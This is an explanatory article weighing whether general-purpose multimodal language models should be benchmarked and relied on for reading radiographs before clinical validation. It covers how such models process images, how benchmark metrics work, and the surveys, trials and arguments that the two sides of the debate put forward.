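# Whether multimodal language models should be benchmarked and accepted for reading radiographs before clinical validation

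## How these models read a radiograph and how diagnostic tools are validated

A radiograph is a single flat X-ray image, for example of a chest, wrist or jaw, whereas a CT or MRI scan produces a stack of slices. In ordinary care, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading such images, writes a report on it. Anyone can now also get a reading from a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all do this. Their makers sell them as general-purpose tools, not as medical devices, but patients and clinicians already use them on X-rays.

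Researchers have tested few of these uses on patients, but they have benchmarked the models many times, which means scoring them on a fixed set of cases with known answers. People disagree about what anyone should be allowed to do on the basis of such a score. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the models work and how diagnostic tools are normally validated.

### From pixels to text

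The companies behind the commercial models publish little about their inner workings, so a research model makes a better example. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, give every step for MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic that drafts chest X-ray reports:

1. Software converts the image from DICOM, the standard hospital format, into a PNG picture with 256 levels of grey, and shrinks it until the shorter side measures 518 pixels.
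2. An image encoder, a neural network with 87 million parameters, divides a 518 × 518 picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches. The encoder turns each one into a list of numbers, an image token.
3. A small adapter network translates the image tokens into the kind of numbers that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model, with 13 billion parameters, receives image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. The text includes the instructions, the reason for the examination and the previous report.
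5. The language model writes the findings one token at a time, each chosen in the light of everything already in the sequence, its own output included.

Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, describe the same chain of encoder, connector and language model across the medical models that generate text. In step 5, the language model produces a likely continuation of a sequence in which the image is only one part, and it learned what is likely from a huge number of existing texts. It can therefore produce a fluent, plausible report even when the image tokens contribute very little.

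The makers of the general-purpose models do document how they divide images into patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude uses patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and its recent models shrink any image that exceeds 2,576 pixels on the long side or 4,784 patches in total. OpenAI uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so a radiograph of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels needs 4,096 patches. The "high" setting of GPT-6 Astra allows 2,500, so the software first reduces the image to 1,600 × 1,600 pixels, while the default setting leaves it at full size. The older GPT-4o, which many earlier studies tested, normally received images with the shorter side reduced to 768 pixels, so its poor scores may partly reflect lower resolution.

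MedGemma, a downloadable model that Google trained further on medical images and text, compresses images more heavily. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists a fixed input of 896 × 896 pixels and only 256 tokens per image, or one token for every 56 × 56 pixels. It is unclear how much this matters. *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025) reports that performance on portable chest X-rays fell steadily as the resolution dropped from 512 to 128 to 64 pixels a side, but 128 and 64 are far below any resolution the commercial models use.

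### What a phone photograph leaves out

A DICOM file has a header that holds the patient's details, the machine settings and the dimensions of the image. *Automatic classification of medical image modality and anatomical location* explains that conversion to JPEG or PNG removes this information. JPEG also discards some picture detail to save space. Claude and ChatGPT accept JPEG and PNG files but not DICOM, and both Anthropic and OpenAI state that their models process no metadata. The model therefore receives the patient's age or the scale of the picture only if the user types it in. Conversion usually loses grey levels too. A radiologist at a workstation can adjust the contrast of the original to look behind the heart, but an 8-bit copy has lost part of the range this requires.

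MAIRA-X takes the current frontal view, the side view, the previous frontal image, the previous report and the reason for the examination. Sharma and colleagues chose these inputs because earlier work had found that they improve reports, and that the prior image and report reduce comparisons with scans that never took place. A patient who uploads a single frontal view supplies none of the other inputs. This reflects users' habits more than the software's limits, since the Claude app takes up to 20 images in a message.

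Several groups have measured how much accuracy is lost when software reads a photograph of an X-ray instead of the original file. Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, collected phone pictures of chest X-rays on computer monitors and ran them through a classifier trained on the original files. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The average AUC over six findings fell from 0.86 on the original files to 0.77 on the photographs. Retraining on images altered to resemble photographs brought it back to 0.84.

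Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the analog divide*, tested photographs of printed films instead, using tuberculosis screening images from Ho Chi Minh City. The photographs were good, taken from a tripod in a darkened room. They set the software to catch 53 of the 58 tuberculosis cases with either the original files or the photographs. Among the 1,408 people without the disease, false alarms rose from about 150 with the files to about 266 with the photographs.

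Both of those studies used classifiers built for chest X-rays. For multimodal language models, the closest evidence is *MedFM-Robust* (2026), which deliberately degraded medical images and asked the models questions about them. Blur caused the largest losses in accuracy. The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped 36.1 points from an accuracy of 67.0%, while GPT-4o mini dropped fewer than 8. Subtracting a fixed amount from a model's clean-image score therefore won't reliably predict how it will do with a phone picture.

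### Three kinds of tool

"AI that reads X-rays" covers three rather different products, and evidence about one does not automatically transfer to the others.

Single-task classifiers score a radiograph for one disease or for each finding on a fixed list. Genki, the tuberculosis software in the Ho Chi Minh City study, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the screening programme chooses the cut-off above which a person goes on to a sputum test. Regulators clear such classifiers as devices for a stated use. Some cover as many as 130 conditions, but *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are still limited to labels chosen in advance.

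Specialised report-drafting models such as MAIRA-X write free text. MAIRA-X's developers trained it on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic studies and intend it only for drafts, with a radiologist verifying every finding before signing the report.

General-purpose models have no stated diagnostic use, and their makers warn against using them for diagnosis. OpenAI calls its models "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans". Anthropic writes that Claude "is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans such as CTs or MRIs". Neither warning mentions plain radiographs, though OpenAI rules out using its models for any medical advice and Anthropic tells users not to treat Claude's output as a substitute for medical advice. MedGemma does have medical training, but Google offers it to developers as something to build on and says it "isn't yet clinical-grade".

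For testing, the main difference between these products is how open-ended their output is. A tuberculosis score has one meaning, and a sputum test can check it. A general-purpose model will respond to any question about any body part, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. Any test of such a model therefore covers only one prompt on one type of case.

### How testers score a reading

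Pal and colleagues built one of the larger benchmarks, ReXVQA. They took 160,000 chest X-ray studies with their reports from four US health systems, used GPT-4o to turn the reports into roughly 696,000 four-option questions, and asked radiologists to check samples. In an early sample of 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one right answer and 3.3% mentioned findings not in the report. After revisions, a later study with 300 questions found two errors. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

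The reference standard is the answer that testers treat as true. In ReXVQA it is the original report, which is cheap and plentiful but sometimes wrong. Radiologists who reviewed original Mayo Clinic reports for Sharma and colleagues found at least one error in about 15% of them. A CT scan is a stricter standard, and Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues (2026) used it in *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* to check readings of panoramic dental X-rays. Codlin and colleagues combined a radiologist's reading, a second computer program and a sputum test. But nobody whose X-ray was rated normal by both the radiologist and the program had the sputum test, so a case that both missed would count as healthy.

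Given a reference standard, every yes-or-no reading falls into one of four boxes. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, asked three general-purpose models whether a finding was present, using 750 images with it and 750 without. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), the rates they report correspond to these counts:

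| | Edema present | Edema absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "present" | 730 (true positives, TP) | 569 (false positives, FP) |
| Model answers "absent" | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 181 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures all come from this table:

- Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model calls positive: TP / (TP + FN) = 730 / 750 = 97.3%
- Specificity, the share of healthy cases that it calls negative: TN / (TN + FP) = 181 / 750 = 24.1%
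- Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 730 / 1,299 = 56.2%
- Negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct: TN / (TN + FN) = 181 / 201 = 90.0%
- Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity: (97.3% + 24.1%) / 2 = 60.7%

The model had a sensitivity of 97.3%, but it also called edema in most of the healthy images. Balanced accuracy accounts for such errors, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Plain accuracy can be high for such a model. In the tuberculosis study, 96% of the people did not have the disease, so a program that always output "normal" would have been 96% accurate. Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is, and the 56.2% here comes from a test set in which half the patients were ill.

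AUC can also mislead. Haupt and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then used the confidence scores to rank the images and compute an AUC. GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC for edema, 0.836, yet its answers caught 4.3% of the cases, about 32 of 750. It ranked the images fairly well but answered "absent" for nearly all of them. A hospital could fix this in a classifier by moving the cut-off, but someone typing a question into a chat window can't.

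### The stages of evidence

Clinical validation is evidence that a tool is safe and useful for its intended purpose, patients and workflow. Authors differ slightly in how they divide the process of gathering that evidence, but for imaging tools they usually describe five stages.

Validation starts with a retrospective test on outside data, which are stored images from hospitals that had no part in training. Only outside data can show whether a tool has learned to recognize the disease or the quirks of one hospital's images. The classifier that Kuo and colleagues built averaged 0.86 on images from its home database and about 0.75 on images from another, even before phone cameras were involved. Benchmarks belong to this stage. For general-purpose models, it is often unclear what counts as outside data, because their training material may include public image collections.

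In a reader study of MAIRA-X, nine radiologists reviewed 600 imaging studies. Three of them read each report, without knowing whether a colleague or the model had written it. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the human-written ones. A benchmark score doesn't provide the human error rate or separate critical errors from trivial ones. These error rates are uncertain, though, because for more than 80% of the flagged errors, only one of the three reviewers had flagged anything. The images also came from past exams, and no patient's care depended on the outcome. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether checking a draft is faster than dictating a report, or whether radiologists would approve a draft that left something out.

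In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases as they arrive, but the treating clinicians never see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a trial of a model that predicted from kidney ultrasound which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images but only 0.50 on live cases, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG files and the live images were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUC to 0.85.

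No amount of testing on the old images would have exposed that fault. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that a silent trial also picks up missing data, delays and the number of alerts that staff would face. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review of silent trials, which found that methods varied widely and clear guidance was lacking.

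The next stage is prospective use, when clinicians see the output and may act on it. Researchers can then observe for the first time whether clinicians defer to the tool too readily, override it when it is right, or work more slowly because of it. If patients then do better, the tool might be the reason, but so might extra staff or a milder winter.

A randomised trial deals with that problem by assigning the tool to patients or clinicians at random, so it can show whether the tool itself changed patient outcomes. *AI as an intervention* stresses that such trials are expensive. Many also provide weaker evidence than a randomised design allows. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools, of which 59% ran at a single centre and only a third reported how patients responded to treatment.

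### Measuring and accepting

Whether to benchmark these models before clinical validation is a separate question from whether to accept them. Benchmarking means scoring general-purpose models on radiographs now, while the later stages of validation are still missing. This exposes no patient to a wrong reading, although a published score may encourage people to use the model. Accepting a model means relying on its readings in care.

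Patients, clinicians, hospitals and regulators face different choices about whether to accept a model. A patient at home can decide alone, without evidence. A clinician may want a second opinion overnight. A hospital sets rules for its staff and is responsible for the results. A regulator decides whether a company may market a model for diagnosis, and none of the three models that Haupt and colleagues tested is an approved device. A score that reasonably satisfies a clinician who will also look at the image may be worth very little to a patient who cannot interpret the image.

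Three positions have formed. Supporters of testing and provisional use want researchers to benchmark the models now, and would let people use the better ones with safeguards while clinical evidence accumulates. Supporters of waiting hold that a benchmark score cannot justify relying on a model's reading, and that a model should be accepted only once it has been clinically validated for a defined use. Supporters of filtering would use benchmarks to reject weak models and choose which ones go on to trials, and would base acceptance on the trial results.

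## The case for testing and provisional use now

Supporters of testing and provisional use start from what people are already doing. Their argument has four premises:

1. Patients and clinicians already show scans to general-purpose models.
2. They will carry on whether or not anyone evaluates the models.
3. A clinical trial takes longer than a model stays current.
4. For many patients, the alternative to a model's reading is a late reading or none.

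The argument is meant to show that researchers should benchmark the models now, and that people may meanwhile rely on the better ones, with safeguards such as a later check by a radiologist. Different people have argued for different parts of this, and some support the benchmarking but not the reliance.

### How many people upload scans

Most polls about patients' use of chatbots ask about written results, so they are weak evidence that patients also use chatbots to read images. A patient who pastes an X-ray report into ChatGPT and asks what "atelectasis" means wants help understanding what a radiologist has already found, while one who uploads the X-ray itself and asks what is wrong wants the model to do the radiologist's job.

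Three large American surveys from 2026 come closest to the question. The American Medical Association surveyed doctors for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled the public, as did Pew Research Center for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 50 difficult scans, also includes a small informal survey.

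| Survey | Sample and dates | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,692 US physicians, 15 January to 2 February 2026 | How much they want patients to use AI for "interpretation of radiology reports and images" | 46% never or rarely, 31% sometimes or definitely |
| AMA | Same survey | Whether their own practice uses AI for "assistive diagnosis" | 17% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, 24 February to 2 March 2026 | Whether they used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses | 19% |
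| KFF | Same poll | Whether they have entered personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, into an AI tool | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22 to 28 June 2026 | Whether they ever use chatbots to help understand lab results | 20% |
| Datta and colleagues | 10 radiologists and trainees, 2025 or earlier | Use of consumer AI apps for difficult cases, including a preliminary reading of the images | "Widespread", with no count |

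None of the large surveys counts uploaded images. The AMA's question about patients combines reports with images, so doctors who object only to chatbots reading images could not say so. It also measures what doctors want rather than what patients do, which doctors are in a poor position to know. Among doctors, 30% think most of their patients probably use AI, while 29% have never had a patient mention it. The AMA (2026) overstated the result when its press release said that nearly half of physicians "strongly oppose" such use, since only 25% chose "never" and another 21% chose "rarely".

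The 17% who use AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, may be using very different tools, since the category covers both a hospital's approved X-ray software and a chatbot on a doctor's phone.

KFF's 13% is more useful because it sets a rough ceiling on the share of American adults who had given a scan to an AI tool by early March 2026. This assumes respondents counted an uploaded X-ray as personal medical information. The true share is presumably much lower, since lab results and doctor's notes are easier to copy into a chat.

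OpenAI's figures are much larger and even less specific. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so every week. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), also citing OpenAI, gives the weekly number as more than 230 million. By August it had passed 300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*. The article also describes a growing share of patients uploading "lab results and imaging reports", which are again reports rather than images.

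"Healthcare" is a broad category here, including nearly two million messages a week about health insurance in the United States. OpenAI counted those messages and ranked the states by questions from areas without a nearby hospital, so it could presumably count uploaded X-rays too, but it has not published that number in the report.

Users' uploads to Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, are the best public evidence that people submit the images themselves. In late 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, suggested that users submit medical scans to Grok. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Elon Musk asked people to upload their health data. X users obliged*, describes users submitting X-rays, MRIs and CT scans over the following weeks and asking for diagnoses. Musk called Grok "already quite accurate" and asked people to report its errors. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk asked people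 to upload their medical data to X*, reports that Musk repeated the suggestion in January 2026. He wrote "Try it!" when reposting a video from the previous June in which he told people that they could upload X-rays and get a diagnosis.

The reported results were mixed. Some users praised Grok, including one who was pleased with its reading of a brain tumour. But it also mistook a broken clavicle for a dislocated shoulder, a "textbook case" of tuberculosis for a spinal problem, and a mammogram of a benign cyst for an image of testicles. These reports don't give an error rate, because people post the striking hits and misses and leave out the dull cases, and no one seems to have counted the uploads. Privacy specialists objected that the US law protecting medical records in a hospital does not cover a scan that a patient posts to a chatbot.

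Evidence about clinicians is thinner. Datta and colleagues describe trainees opening OpenAI, Gemini, Grok and Claude models on their phones for help with hard cases, where they would once have asked a colleague. But they call the reports that trainees increasingly rely on these tools anecdotal. They also ran a pilot survey of ten people, but publish neither the questions nor the number who answered yes. Even if all ten had said yes and were a random sample of radiologists, the true share could be as low as about 70%, and a pilot survey this small is unlikely to use a random sample.

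The first premise is true, and that is enough to justify testing the models. But nobody has published a good figure for how many patients or clinicians ask a general-purpose model to read a radiograph, so it is unclear how urgent the problem is or whether uploaded X-rays are a large or small part of health use.

### Why supporters don't want to wait for trials

Use of AI for health information has grown without clinical validation. A KFF poll in May 2026 found that 29% of American adults used it at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Supporters of testing complain that the debate over how to evaluate AI in clinics often ignores what consumers are already doing, and Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026) makes the same complaint.

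This shows that people don't wait for evaluation, though uploads would surely fall if a company made its model refuse to interpret X-rays. If researchers merely decline to test the models, patients can still upload their scans, but they will have only the makers' claims and other users' stories to help them decide whether to trust the readings.

The premise about time is easiest to see in mammography. Fortune (2024) reported initial results in May 2024 from a Swedish trial in which one radiologist working with AI found 20% more cancers than two radiologists without it. GPT-4o was released that same week. The full results, covering about 106,000 women, appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, when GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, had been out for five months. If the trial had tested GPT-4o, the full results would have described a model that most people no longer used.

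The breadth of a general-purpose model adds to the problem. OpenAI argues that if regulators evaluate such products disease by disease, they could end up requesting data on "every potential disease", which it considers neither feasible nor necessary. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the practical difficulty is real, because users can ask a chatbot about any bone or organ, whereas a mammography trial covers a single use.

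One good reply is that the short life of a model is a commercial choice. A company that wanted clinical evidence could keep one version available for the length of a trial, as makers of medical devices have to. Another is that randomised trials are the slowest kind of evidence. A reader study or a silent trial can finish much sooner, and the silent trial of the kidney model revealed a fault that tests on stored images had missed.

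Rapid turnover also counts against relying on benchmark scores, because a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, which may have lost some abilities while gaining others. But benchmarks are quicker to repeat than clinical validation. Datta and colleagues tested GPT-5 with their 50 cases on 12 August 2025, five days after its release. The pace of new models is therefore a strong argument for frequent testing, but a much weaker one for trusting a model that has passed only quick tests.

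### When there is no radiologist to ask

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports his remarks at a panel discussion on 25 March 2026. Katz said hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they were willing to take on the regulatory side. He proposed that AI read images first and radiologists check only those it flags as abnormal. He expected major savings and better access to breast cancer screening. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said this would be "a game-changer" for a hospital like hers.

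Katz was talking about software that already reads mammograms and X-rays in hospitals, not about chatbots. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, calls better interpretation of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and points to the randomised trials behind it. No comparable evidence exists for a general-purpose model reading a radiograph. Someone who cites Katz in favour of asking Grok about a chest X-ray is therefore relying on evidence for a different product.

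Radiologists objected to the proposal even for that product. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

On the same panel, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from its AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That is a negative predictive value of 99.97%. Most women who attend screening do not have cancer, so even a program that called every mammogram normal would have a high negative predictive value. If 50 in every 10,000 women had cancer, it would be 99.5%. Missing three cancers would still be far better than missing 50. Under Katz's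 plan, however, no radiologist would look at the images the software called normal, so nobody would catch those three at the time.

Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, makes a more general argument in "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have" (October 2024). On this view, it is fairer to compare an AI system with the care a patient would really get, which may be hurried, late or missing, than with an excellent specialist with time to spare, whom many patients can't see.

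In *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes To Drive AI* (Timmerman Report, 2024), Kohane was asked which medical specialties would adopt AI first. He replied that the shortage of doctors mattered more, "because there's literally no doctor to replace". He was speaking of primary care, where he envisioned nurse practitioners and physician assistants working with AI. A trained person would still be present, unlike when a patient uses a chatbot alone, but the comparison with existing care applies to both.

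According to the Timmerman Report, Kohane thinks there are also too few "traditional radiologists," meaning those who read images instead of performing procedures. The report gives no number, but a national shortage figure would be less useful than it seems, because the argument depends on how long a particular patient waits for a particular reading. A country can be short of radiologists and still get emergency X-rays read within the hour, while routine ones wait for weeks.

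The available figures are about access to doctors in general. Among Americans who used AI for health, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18%, including 38% of those under 30, said the same of having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, and that people more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital send over 580,000 health messages a week.

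Radiographs differ from most of the problems behind these numbers because people who can't get to a clinic have no X-ray to upload. Places with X-ray machines usually arrange for a person to read the images, so patients who do have an X-ray mostly face a delay, either overnight until the report arrives or for days between seeing the report online and discussing it at an appointment. KFF found that 28% of users turned to AI partly because they had test results before they could talk to a provider about them. Many of those people need a report explained rather than an image read.

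The access argument is strongest where a clinic has an X-ray machine but nobody trained to interpret the images, which is likely where patients get no reading at all. Even there, a chatbot may not be the best substitute for a radiologist. Tuberculosis programmes can use purpose-built classifiers such as the one tested in Ho Chi Minh City, and according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, nearly three-quarters of the more than 1,000 AI applications that US regulators have cleared are for radiology. If chatbots are to be judged against the available alternatives, the comparison should include these products.

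A reading is not always better than no reading. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that patients can claim access to medical AI as part of a right to good care. It also argues that poor care may be worse than no care, because it leads to wrong diagnoses and wrong treatment. Patients are therefore entitled to AI only to the extent that it significantly improves their outcomes, and nobody has measured whether general-purpose models do so.

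### From "already used" to "should be accepted"

People already upload X-rays to these models, and if they will keep doing so regardless, they are better off knowing how often the models are wrong. This argument requires hardly any other assumptions, and it supports both benchmarking the models and telling the public the results.

The fact that many people use the models does not show that the readings help them, so it is not a reason to rely on those readings. Datta and colleagues accept that clinicians and patients are using the models and give this as a reason to test them. They also caution against unsupervised clinical use, because every model they tested scored below the trainees.

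Companies tend to move more quickly from existing use to launching a product. At an event on its own forum, OpenAI described how people already use ChatGPT to make sense of their results between appointments, called this an opportunity and a responsibility, and said "that's why we launched ChatGPT Health". Healthcare Dive notes that technology firms in general point to existing use when they present their health chatbots. Wide use is a sensible reason to make a product safer, but it isn't enough to show that the product's answers are right.

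The missing step is a claim about benefit: that relying on the model leaves patients at least as well off as whatever they would have done without it. The terms of that comparison can be written down. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the disease, and let *B* be the benefit when the model catches a case, *R* the harm when it wrongly reassures someone who is ill, and *F* the harm of a false alarm, all measured against what would have happened without the model. Leaving aside the value of correct reassurance, the average net benefit per patient is:

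*p* × sensitivity × *B* − *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *R* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *F*

A benchmark can estimate a model's sensitivity and specificity, at least for the cases it includes, but not *B*, *R* or *F*, which depend heavily on what would happen without the model. If a radiologist will read the patient's X-ray tomorrow, *B* is only the value of knowing a day earlier, while *R* could be large, because a patient who believes the lungs are clear may not go back for the result. If nobody would otherwise read the X-ray, *R* is close to zero, since a wrong "normal" changes little. *B* might be large in that case, but only if the patient can get treatment once the model finds something, and people who can't get an X-ray read often can't get treatment either.

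A single accuracy score can't show which model is better for a particular patient or clinic, as the fluid-in-the-lungs test by Haupt and colleagues illustrates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition and the models perform as they did in that test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch 97 of the 100 and raise about 683 false alarms among the other 900. GPT-5.4 would catch about 4 and wrongly reassure about 96. For patients who will also get a radiologist's reading, GPT-5.4 is more dangerous, because some of the 96 might not wait for that reading. In a remote clinic with no radiologist, GPT-5.4's misses would mostly leave patients no worse off than before, while Gemini's false alarms could occupy the only ambulance.

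In a *JAMA* commentary in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued that AI already matches or exceeds physicians on several core tasks, and may soon provide better care alone than doctors do with or without it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji responds that in past efforts to improve hospital quality, following recommended practices more often has not reliably made patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenya in which AI improved the process of care but not the outcomes. Emanuel and Khosla were writing about medicine as a whole. Applying their claim to radiographs would require evidence that general-purpose models match radiologists on ordinary cases, and that patients who act on the readings do better.

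Provisional use needs less than this, because its safeguards are meant to keep *R* and *F* small. The usual safeguard is that the patient sees a doctor anyway. KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest presumably had trivial questions, but a lot of people still skip this safeguard. It also fails for the patients in the access argument, who are assumed to have no doctor to see.

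### Whether published scores encourage use

Publishing benchmark results could itself do harm. A headline that a chatbot has matched doctors on X-rays could lead more people to try it, and they may not read as far as the limitations.

There is some reason to worry. People sent scans to Grok after Musk told them it was accurate. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* notes that OpenAI marketed GPT-5 as particularly capable for health questions, and Datta and colleagues complain that makers advertise "expert-level" performance on the basis of clean, easy datasets. Rankings can also mislead. Rogelberg mentions a 2025 comparison on 35,711 brain MRI slices in which Grok detected disease better than Gemini and GPT-4o. That result is easy to repeat, but all three models could be poor. However, these are cases of promotion by owners and makers, so they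 don't show how much an independent score adds.

Supporters of testing answer with harm reduction, the public health approach of making a risky activity less dangerous when people will do it anyway. Companies will publish flattering numbers regardless, and if independent researchers publish nothing, those numbers will go unchallenged. Independent testers can also report what a marketing department would leave out, such as which findings a model misses and how often it gives a different answer to the same image. They can also steer people to safer uses. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* points family doctors to a handout on low-stakes uses, such as translating medical jargon. Doctors in the AMA survey make a similar distinction, with 68% comfortable with patients asking AI about medications and side effects, compared with 31% for radiology.

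Which effect is larger probably depends on who hears about the score. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 69% told KFF that they trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. A bad score could make the trusting users more careful, while few of the others would have uploaded a scan anyway. A good score is more likely to bring in new users than to change the behaviour of existing ones, who already trust the tools. The harm-reduction reply is therefore more convincing for unfavourable results than for the favourable ones that companies are most eager to quote.

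The argument that people will use these models anyway is weaker when a hospital makes the decision. Nobody can stop patients from using a chatbot at home, so informing them may be the best option left. A hospital can set rules for its staff and buy them a tool with better evidence. It may not be able to see what trainees do on their own phones. That is a good reason to teach trainees how often these models fail, but a poor reason to make the models part of the hospital's service.

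## The case for waiting for clinical validation

Most supporters of waiting accept benchmarking but object to relying on a model just because it scored well. They think a diagnostic tool should be accepted based on evidence that it works for a stated use, on the patients who will get it and when used by the people who will operate it. The makers of general-purpose models don't state a diagnostic use, so there is no specific use to validate, and a high score on stored images can't make up for that.

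Supporters of waiting also think that whoever makes or deploys the tool should have to show that it is safe, rather than sceptics having to show that it is dangerous. The maker has the data and earns the money, and the hospital decides whether to use the tool. The patient usually can't check the reading and suffers if it is wrong. When nobody has tested a use, supporters of waiting count that against the tool, whereas Kohane would first ask what care the patient can get without it.

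### What the professional bodies ask for

O'Reilly (2026) reports in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that the American Medical Association (AMA) wants AI to be "clinically validated". In the AMA's survey, 88% of doctors called robust validation of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption. Few doctors would call validation unimportant, so the result shows little about how much evidence they would want. The AMA has since asked for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI, which presumably means requiring more evidence for a tool that diagnoses than for one that explains a report.

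In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a letter to hold off on creating a route to market for AI that works without a radiologist. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that one of their reasons was that researchers had no agreed criteria for ensuring such software would work equally well at different hospitals. In January 2024 the two societies joined the European Society of Radiology and the Canadian and Australasian bodies in a statement that, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*, sets out concerns for developers, regulators and purchasers.

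The ACR's council went further in May 2026 and approved the college's first practice parameter for imaging AI, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). In the draft put to the vote, the proper user of an imaging AI tool is a licensed physician who could do the same job without it and can judge whether its output is valid. That includes a radiologist checking a draft report, but excludes a patient at home and also a nurse in a clinic with no radiologist, the user on whom the access argument is based. The draft covers generative tools that the FDA does not regulate. Under the draft, practices should also test each tool locally, record which version they run and watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or machines change. These provisions are not binding, since the ACR treats its parameters as educational and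 not as a legal standard.

The Doctors Council (2026), a New York doctors' union, made a different argument in response to Katz's proposal to let AI read images first. It urged the hospital system to "value healers over algorithms" and said it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' expertise without replacing it. This argument is about who should do the work, and it would still apply if a trial showed that the software was better, so it doesn't support waiting for a trial. Radiologists and their unions have jobs at stake, much as technology companies have sales at stake, and their conclusions should be judged by the reasons they give.

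Even people who want tools proven safe disagree about who should be responsible for proving it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working, though "that's not always happening", and that hospitals should vet them. With a chatbot, the maker disclaims diagnostic use and no hospital is involved, so the burden falls on the patient.

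### Intended use in American law

Under US federal law, software intended for diagnosing disease is a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that help doctors make decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. A company that sells a program for reading chest X-rays therefore needs the FDA's authorisation, even if a doctor checks every result.

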